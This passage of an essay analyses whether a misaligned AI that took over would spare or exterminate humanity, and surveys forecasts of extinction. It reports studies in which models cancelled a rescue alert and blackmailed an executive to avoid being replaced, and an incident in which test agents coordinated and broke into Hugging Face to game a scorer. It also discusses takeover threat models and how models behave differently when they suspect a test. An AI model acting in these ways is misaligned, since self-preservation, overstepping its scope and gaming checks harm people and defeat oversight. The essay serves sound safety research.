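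Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines a stranger version in which a human civilisation has built a safe superintelligence and settled many planets. The civilisation runs very realistic computer simulations of worlds like ours at the moment when a misaligned AI takes over. If the simulated AI leaves people alone and alters itself so that it will never harm them, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets. If the AI harms people, the civilisation stops it, and at best it continues running on a server.

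An AI that took over our world couldn't immediately tell whether it was in the real world or in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it would give up one planet in the real world or gain ten in a simulation. If it puts the chance of a simulation at q, it expects to gain 10q planets and lose 1 − q, so it should spare people if q is more than one in eleven. If the offer were 1,000 planets, a chance of about one in 1,000 would be enough.

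Matolcsi quotes several doubts from Soares. The first is that successful civilisations may be too rare to have enough to trade. If our survival depended on 75 coin tosses all landing heads, only about one possible history in 38 billion trillion would contain survivors. They would struggle to secure a single star for everyone else, even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. He adds that the successful histories could have split from ours 200 years ago, when much more was still undecided.

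Soares also thinks the survivors would have trouble working out whom to pay, since one AI might want paper clips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the simulations remove this problem because the AI receives planets, which it can use as it likes. Soares still has doubts, because the survivors might have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi answers that a few people willing to pay would be enough, and he intends to be one of them.

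The idea is more coherent than it sounds, but it depends on how an AI would reason about its own situation, which nobody knows. It also requires the AI to commit itself early, before it is able to find out whether its world is real. And a buyer might accept brain scans instead of living people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of our brains and sell them to aliens, in which case humanity would be extinct until someone chose to revive it. Greenblatt takes this kind of trade seriously as a reason for survival, but in a comment on Soares' essay he called it "totally insane to depend on this".

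### Weak and dominant AIs

A weak AI has a stronger motive for mass killing than a capable one. It could lose everything if people switched it off, so r might be a half instead of a billionth, and a slight concern for human life could not outweigh that. But u is also large, because the AI would soon fail without people to maintain it. It would therefore have reason to threaten or kill those who opposed it and keep the rest at work. Starting a massacre would also be dangerous for it, since people who knew they were going to die would have nothing to lose by fighting.

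Humanity may be in the most danger after machines can do all the work but before the AI is sure it could defeat humans. People would then be of no use to the AI but still a threat to it. The length of this period could matter more than how kind the AI is, because only strong concern for people would restrain it during that time.

A dominant AI could kill everyone but would gain almost nothing from doing so. The other considerations are also so small that the outcome would depend on its aims. Christiano points out that a slight preference for people to die would matter as much as a slight preference for them to live.

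### Reasons to hunt the last survivors

Most of these motives would stop applying before everyone was dead. An AI that kills to win a war has no need to continue once it has won. An AI that fears people will build a rival superintelligence has little reason to fear 500 islanders without electricity, whose descendants might need thousands of years to rebuild an industrial society. It could wait and watch for power stations, which are visible from orbit. It would also gain very little from taking the islanders' land.

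RAND's researchers thought the last groups of people would die only if someone sought extinction, and few of the motives in this section would lead an AI to do that. An AI might do so if its aim required that no humans exist, or if it was extraordinarily cautious. Caution is hard to dismiss as a motive because searching for survivors might take a tiny share of the AI's resources. An AI indifferent to humans would search the Earth if doing so used a trillionth of its resources and it saw a two-in-a-trillion chance that some forgotten village would one day cause it to lose everything.

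Leaving the islanders alone would not be enough to save them if the AI's industry kept growing and heating the planet. Keeping the planet cool would delay the AI as much for one village as for eight billion people, so an AI that wouldn't accept a month's delay for humanity wouldn't accept it for 500 islanders either. But a shelter takes fewer resources if it holds fewer people. An AI that cared too little to protect the Earth might still care enough to house a village, though it would have to find the villagers first.

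If the idea of trade works at all, it also applies to the survivors of an AI takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for every person it killed during the takeover, but would still give it two planets if it left some human population permanently alive and free. An AI that had already killed billions would then have a reason to spare the rest.

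## What experiments and incidents show about harm and intention in present AI systems

Nobody has built an AI that could take over the world, so nobody can observe whether one would spare the last survivors. But researchers have tested whether present AI systems would let a man die in a staged emergency or start a nuclear war in a game, and how they weigh some people's lives against others'. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company during a test that went wrong. These cases offer some evidence about whether AI systems harm people as an end, as a means or as a side effect.

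### How to test what a machine intends

The test that told the dam directors apart comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, in which Francis Rhys Ward and his co-authors also write it as an inequality. In simplified form, an agent that does A intended an outcome Y if there is some other action B for which:

value of A ≤ value of B with Y guaranteed

"Value" means how well the agent expects to do by its own standards.

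In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him and the trouble of the fire takes away 1, so burning the garage is worth 9. If he were certain to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed by something else, leaving the garage alone would still be worth nothing to him and he would still burn it, so her loss was a side effect.

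Another of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has done so. It would not resist if it were certain to stay on, so the resistance is a means of getting the coffee.

Researchers can apply the test using only an AI's behaviour, by changing the situation and watching whether the AI acts differently. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally sits at the far right of each level. Researchers trained an AI to collect the coin, then put the coin directly in front of it. The AI carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to get the coin.

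Ward and his co-authors tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. The researchers also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

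The test can also mislead, because a change that secures the outcome can tell the system something new. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, this would mean GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, it had not recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention made it more cautious. The demonstrations also used only one model and a handful of prompts, so they don't show how often language models have intentions of any kind.

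### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, published in June 2025, directly tested whether a language model would let someone die to avoid being shut down. In the scenario, as the programmer Simon Willison describes it, an executive who plans to shut the model down is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automated alert has gone out to the emergency services, and the model has a tool that can cancel it. Most of the 16 models tested cancelled the alert at least some of the time.

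GPT-4.5's written reasoning makes its motive fairly clear. The researchers had given the AI the goal of serving American interests, and the executive, Kyle, was about to replace it. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, GPT-4.5 wrote that it should "leverage Kyle's current incapacitation to prevent the wipe."

This is harm as a means. If Kyle had been certain to die even with the alert in place, GPT-4.5 would have had no reason to cancel it. Nothing in its reasoning suggests it wanted him dead for any other purpose. Strictly, it only needed him to be unable to carry out the replacement, which is the problem of closeness again, but this distinction would not have changed the outcome for Kyle. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced its action, so changing the threat and observing the response would provide stronger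 evidence.

News reports give more exact figures for a milder scenario than the server room one. In this scenario, the model could blackmail someone over an affair to avoid being replaced. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". An AI office assistant will rarely learn that someone is about to replace it just when it can stop an ambulance from reaching that person. The result shows that many models of that generation would let a person die when the scenario gave them a strong reason, but not that they would look for such a reason.

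Newer models have done much better in the blackmail tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, its models have not blackmailed anyone in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5 and have scored perfectly on its agentic misalignment evaluations. But a model can score well because it was trained on situations like the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented situations that resembled the test. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

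Anthropic then trained a model on examples in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice. This produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text, even though the examples looked much less like the test. Anthropic thinks this training is more likely to carry over to new situations.

Other failures have persisted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. None of these failures involved killing anyone, but they also don't show what a 2026 model would do in the scenario involving Kyle.

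### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose their actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but a model chose it only once. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached all-out war.

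| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (chosen) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (through accidents in the game) |

To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned the order into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe this outcome as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text makes clear that the program imposed it.

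Harm and intention were therefore related in different ways across the games. Gemini threatened to launch everything at its opponent's "population centers" unless the opponent stopped fighting, which would have made civilian deaths a means of coercion. GPT-5.2 tried to avoid cities, so any civilian deaths from its strikes would have been a side effect. In the two wars that GPT-5.2 reached by accident, it did not choose the final step. Payne found that Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools for achieving other goals, with no sign of the horror that may have restrained human leaders since 1945.

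A small change in the situation can also greatly change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. When it played against itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem unusually peaceful. Payne suspects that its safety training raised the threshold for violence without forbidding it, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

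No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent reduced its own violence only a quarter of the time.

The instructions encouraged some of this. They gave each side's leader a personality, one of them unpredictable, and in some scenarios, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. A language model that plays a reckless leader may only be following its instructions. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

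Even the one deliberate choice of all-out war, made by Gemini, was aimed at winning rather than at extinction. RAND's researchers expect people to survive such a war.

### How models weigh human lives

Even slight concern for people might lead a dominant AI to spare them, so it would help to know whether training produces any. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then calculated the values that best explained the choices. They argue that the models have coherent values that emerge in training, and that the models are not merely repeating biases.

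To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve of this form for each country:

U = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of people saved, U is the value the model appears to place on saving them, and a and b are constants fitted to its answers. Two groups have equal value where their curves give the same U. By this measure, saving one person in Japan was worth about as much to GPT-4o as saving ten in the United States. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

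This result is disturbing, but it isn't evidence of indifference, because GPT-4o still preferred saving more people to saving fewer. The shape of the curve may matter more than the ranking of countries. On this curve, going from one survivor to ten adds as much value as going from 800 million to eight billion. An AI that valued lives this way would care a lot about keeping a few people alive and rather little about the rest of us, although the curve isn't reliable at such large numbers.

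There is good reason to doubt the exchange rates, because the researchers made the models choose one option or the other, so a model that valued two lives equally could not give that answer. They asked each question in both orders, which helps if a model favours whichever option comes first, but a slight lean towards one country would remain.

The formula can turn that lean into a large ratio. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.5 and an a of 0.2, one life in one country would be worth about 12 in the other. Halving the difference would reduce the ratio to about 3.5.

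A more basic problem is that a model gives up nothing when it chooses between two sentences. If asked, most models would probably answer that Kyle's life was worth saving. Human survival depends on how much of its own goal an AI would give up to keep people alive, and this method doesn't measure that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Evidence from outside a simulation came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning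 and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and about 60 had this as their main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR used an AI model to classify these motives and had no time to check its work carefully.

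The agents attacked a company to get around a suspected check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. The harm to the company was a side effect, and they gained nothing from it. Most would have had little reason to attack if they had been certain to get the information some other way, and they would still have wanted the information even if somebody else had been certain to do the same damage.

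The agents understood the rules. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back. One refused to join, another continued the attack but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it thought this would manipulate a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

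The agents therefore had some concern for other people, but it rarely outweighed even a small chance of improving a test score, which is closer to indifference than to malice. Self-preservation doesn't explain their behaviour well either, since several gave up their own chance of finishing to run risky experiments for the group. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

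Nobody died in this break-in, and METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse. An agent that ignores a company's property rights to get a better score might still refuse to endanger a life.

### Why more capable systems may behave differently

No experiment tests extinction. The server room scenario put one fictional man at risk, and the nuclear games had no real victims. A test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people much more often when it believed a situation was real than when it suspected a test. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, good results will become less reassuring. But a model might treat an implausible story as fiction and act as its villain. A bad result would then exaggerate the danger.

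A present-day model also depends on people to keep it running, so the fact that it shows no wish to kill everyone is weak evidence about a system that could survive without them. Greater ability could help, since a better model might have realised that nobody was checking how the Hugging Face agents got their answers, but it could also make a system with the same priorities much more destructive.

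Researchers can stage harm as a means to a goal more easily than any other kind, because they only have to put a person in the AI's way. A side effect such as overheating the Earth would be much harder to reproduce, because it might take years to build up and laboratory tests usually end much sooner.

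## What forecasters and researchers estimate

Researchers have asked people to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Many of these estimates combine extinction with other disasters. In a few cases, researchers asked separately about a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity and one that leaves almost nobody alive. The gap between the two answers shows how hard people think it would be to kill everyone.

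### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked both questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The rest were experts, including about 30 on AI. Participants worked in teams over four stages and revised their forecasts as they argued, and FRI gave prizes for the best written arguments.

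FRI couldn't score the long-range forecasts until 2100, so it also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored them on how close they came. This gave them a reason to take the question seriously, but someone can guess other people's opinions well without knowing much about the future.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

| Group and date | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Second figure as a share of the first |
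|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that fewer than one in five AI catastrophes this century would end in extinction, and the experts' figures imply one in four. These shares are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any one person's opinion. In both groups the share is higher for later dates, as we would expect if later AI systems would be better at reaching survivors.

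The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Their estimates imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would lead to extinction, and that an AI catastrophe is roughly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill almost everybody. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this may be because an AI "can deliberately hunt down survivors". In a follow-up survey, the same calculation gives one in 80 for engineered pathogens and about one in 560 for natural ones.

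The teams' written arguments fit that explanation. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to kill remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. A third concluded that an AI would have to be "explicitly focused on causing human extinction", and RAND's researchers reached a similar conclusion three years later. Forecasters on the other side described extinction as a side effect, for example if AI systems cooled the planet to suit their computers or fought one another and killed people in the process.

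One team argued that humanity would survive the worst bioweapon if a single tribe isolated itself completely. That is true under the strict definition of extinction, but the argument is weaker under the tournament's rule, because the tribe would need at least 5,000 members.

Other groups have seen a smaller gap between catastrophe and extinction. When Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed conference participants in 2008, the median estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for it causing extinction. Forecasters on the website Metaculus once gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95% of humanity, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*. But a disaster of that size could leave more than 400 million people alive, so the forecast is weak evidence about whether the last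 few thousand would die.

The tournament participants who best predicted everyone else's answers thought extinction was less likely than other participants did. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.088% and of catastrophe at 1.82%, a ratio of about one in 21. Among the top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, the ratio was about one in 12. Perhaps careful forecasters see more clearly how hard it is to get from catastrophe to extinction. FRI suggests another possible explanation: superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they know what the others think.

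After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the economy just as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' in the original forecasts for 2100, but little more than twice theirs in the conditional forecasts for 2200, so much of the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive and how quickly disaster would follow.

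### How well those forecasts have aged

Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

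This is weak support for the experts' higher estimates of extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, since no one would be alive to confirm a correct prediction.

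The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent expert estimates, but only for catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. If a quarter of catastrophes still led to extinction, as the 2022 experts' medians implied, the 10% figure would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction. But the newer panel is a different group answering after four years of rapid progress, and they might no longer think it so hard for a catastrophe to become extinction.

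The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Some panellists expected such events to frighten governments into action before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Estimates that assume a takeover

In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that AI has taken over and estimates how many people would die. He puts the average at about half of humanity and the chance of extinction at 25%.

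Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to spare them. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%. He thinks this motive would not be enough in about a fifth of those cases, for example because the AI is impatient or racing a rival. That leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has at least a slight motive and that it protects people.

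He then gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal about people. This would outweigh many of those obstacles, so he lowers the fifth to about 15% and the protection rises to 72%. After also allowing that some AI systems may not want rapid growth, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt gives no separate argument for the step from 25% to 15%, though it is his estimate of how hard the last survivors would be to kill. It implies that expansion kills everyone in 60% of the cases where it kills a large share of people. That proportion is much higher than in the tournament, which is reasonable because nobody would have the power to stop the expansion after a takeover.

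Greenblatt adds two smaller risks to the estimate. He gives a 4% chance that everyone dies because the AI actively wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. He also gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone, through the fighting or through the AI's efforts to keep power. The 5% applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction, so it adds 0.85 × 5%, or a little over 4%. The total is about 23%, which he rounds to 25%.

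In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26% of humanity (0.75 × 35%) to the expected death toll. Together with the 25% from extinction, the total is about half of humanity, or more than four billion people today. This is an average over very different outcomes, in some of which almost nobody dies.

By Greenblatt's estimates, extinction is more likely to be a side effect of what an AI does than something it seeks. About 15 of the 23 percentage points come from industrial expansion, and only about four come from an AI killing everyone to win or keep power.

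Greenblatt calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes", and his estimate depends heavily on one guess, the chance that an AI would care about people even a little. One commenter put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. At 12.5%, the chance that a slight motive would protect people would fall from 68% to 10%. With Greenblatt's 60% for the last step unchanged, the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone would be about 54%.

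John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Across all futures, with or without an AI takeover, he puts the chance at 63% that it kills less than 1% of humanity and at 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%. The other 29% includes both extinction and outcomes in which an AI keeps a tiny number of people in something like a zoo, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. This is consistent with his other figures if takeover happens in the 29% and 8% cases and an average of half of humanity dies in the 8% cases, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89%.

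Levin argues that people would fight back once they saw the oceans about to boil, so an AI willing to kill billions as a by-product would soon have a reason to kill the rest. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board. But people on different continents, who are not all in one place as passengers are, would die together only from a shared cause.

Paul Christiano's figures from April 2023 are closer to Greenblatt's. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. He did not give an estimate for everyone dying alongside those figures. Soares and Yudkowsky are near the other extreme. As the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests, they think superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction.

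Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than one in ten within a decade is harder to interpret. The word "could" in Tom's Hardware's headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, is ambiguous, because an AI might become able to kill everyone without doing it. If Hubinger meant that everyone would actually die, someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25% would have to put the chance of a takeover above 40% to agree with him, while someone who accepted Soares' view would have to put it at little more than 10%. The percentage alone doesn't show which of these Hubinger had in mind, or whether he would count a few thousand survivors as extinction.

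### What AI researchers say

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and her colleagues, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences and journals. It included several questions about very bad outcomes, but none was about extinction alone.

In one question, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI. The median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%. In another, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". With disempowerment included, the median was still 5%, but the mean rose to about 16%.

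A different group of respondents answered a third version of the question, which asked about the same outcome resulting from people being unable to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, double the earlier 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% is not very meaningful.

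The choice of average can matter even more than the wording. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimated the risk from AI by comparing it with earlier changes, such as humans gaining control of the world's resources. The estimates ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50%, with an ordinary weighted mean of 5.99%. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the estimates together and taking a root, was 0.0141%, more than 400 times lower, because a few tiny estimates pull it down.

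People who work on AI safety give much higher figures than other AI researchers. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who planned to attend a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the median in the larger survey. A reader pointed out that people who think powerful AI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, and that critics who focus on present-day harms are unlikely to attend such a summit. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, so events in between may explain some of the difference.

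Selection also affects the less worried experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them.

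### Multiplying the safeguards

Another approach is to break the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or governments might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might stop it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity needs only one of these to work, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail:

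P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Here f₁ is the chance that the first safeguard fails, f₂ the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 10% chance of failing gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 66%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine for each safeguard and by a factor of 6,561 for destruction.

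The paper says that someone who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working should put the chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

A more serious risk is that readers will estimate each safeguard's chance of failure without assuming that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose there are four safeguards and an even chance that powerful AI is much harder to manage than people expect. If it is, each safeguard fails 80% of the time, and otherwise each fails 20% of the time. Each safeguard therefore fails half the time on average, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. The true chance is about 21%, because the safeguards tend to fail together. The method accounts for this if people raise their estimate for each later safeguard to reflect the earlier failures, which may be hard to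 do by intuition.

The result also covers outcomes other than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if its population falls drastically over thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if people only lose political control. The chance of extinction is the result multiplied by the probability that everyone dies once all four safeguards have failed. If that probability were one in four, the 6.25% figure would imply about a 1.6% chance of extinction.

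### Where the groups disagree

Superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen. The experts thought one was nearly six times as likely by 2100 as the superforecasters did. The two groups were much closer on how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction, with the experts at 25% and the superforecasters at 18%.

In 2023, FRI looked for the causes of this kind of disagreement by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, the worried group had lowered its estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics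 had raised theirs from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The study counted only extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count, even if they had no say in how it was run. The 20% is therefore closer to an estimate of extinction than most figures for "existential" risk are.

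Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Another main disagreement, though a smaller one than timing, was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and the loss of half the population, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

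One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that a long argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction. The tournament's superforecasters did badly at predicting AI progress, which weakens this point.

People who take AI takeover seriously disagree more about how many people would die than about whether a takeover could happen. Greenblatt, Levin and Soares all think misaligned AI could seize power, but their estimates of the chance that humans would then go extinct range from one in four to near certainty. They disagree about whether an AI would care about people even slightly, and whether slight care would be enough to save humanity.

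Neither disagreement is likely to end soon. Rosenberg and his co-authors looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.
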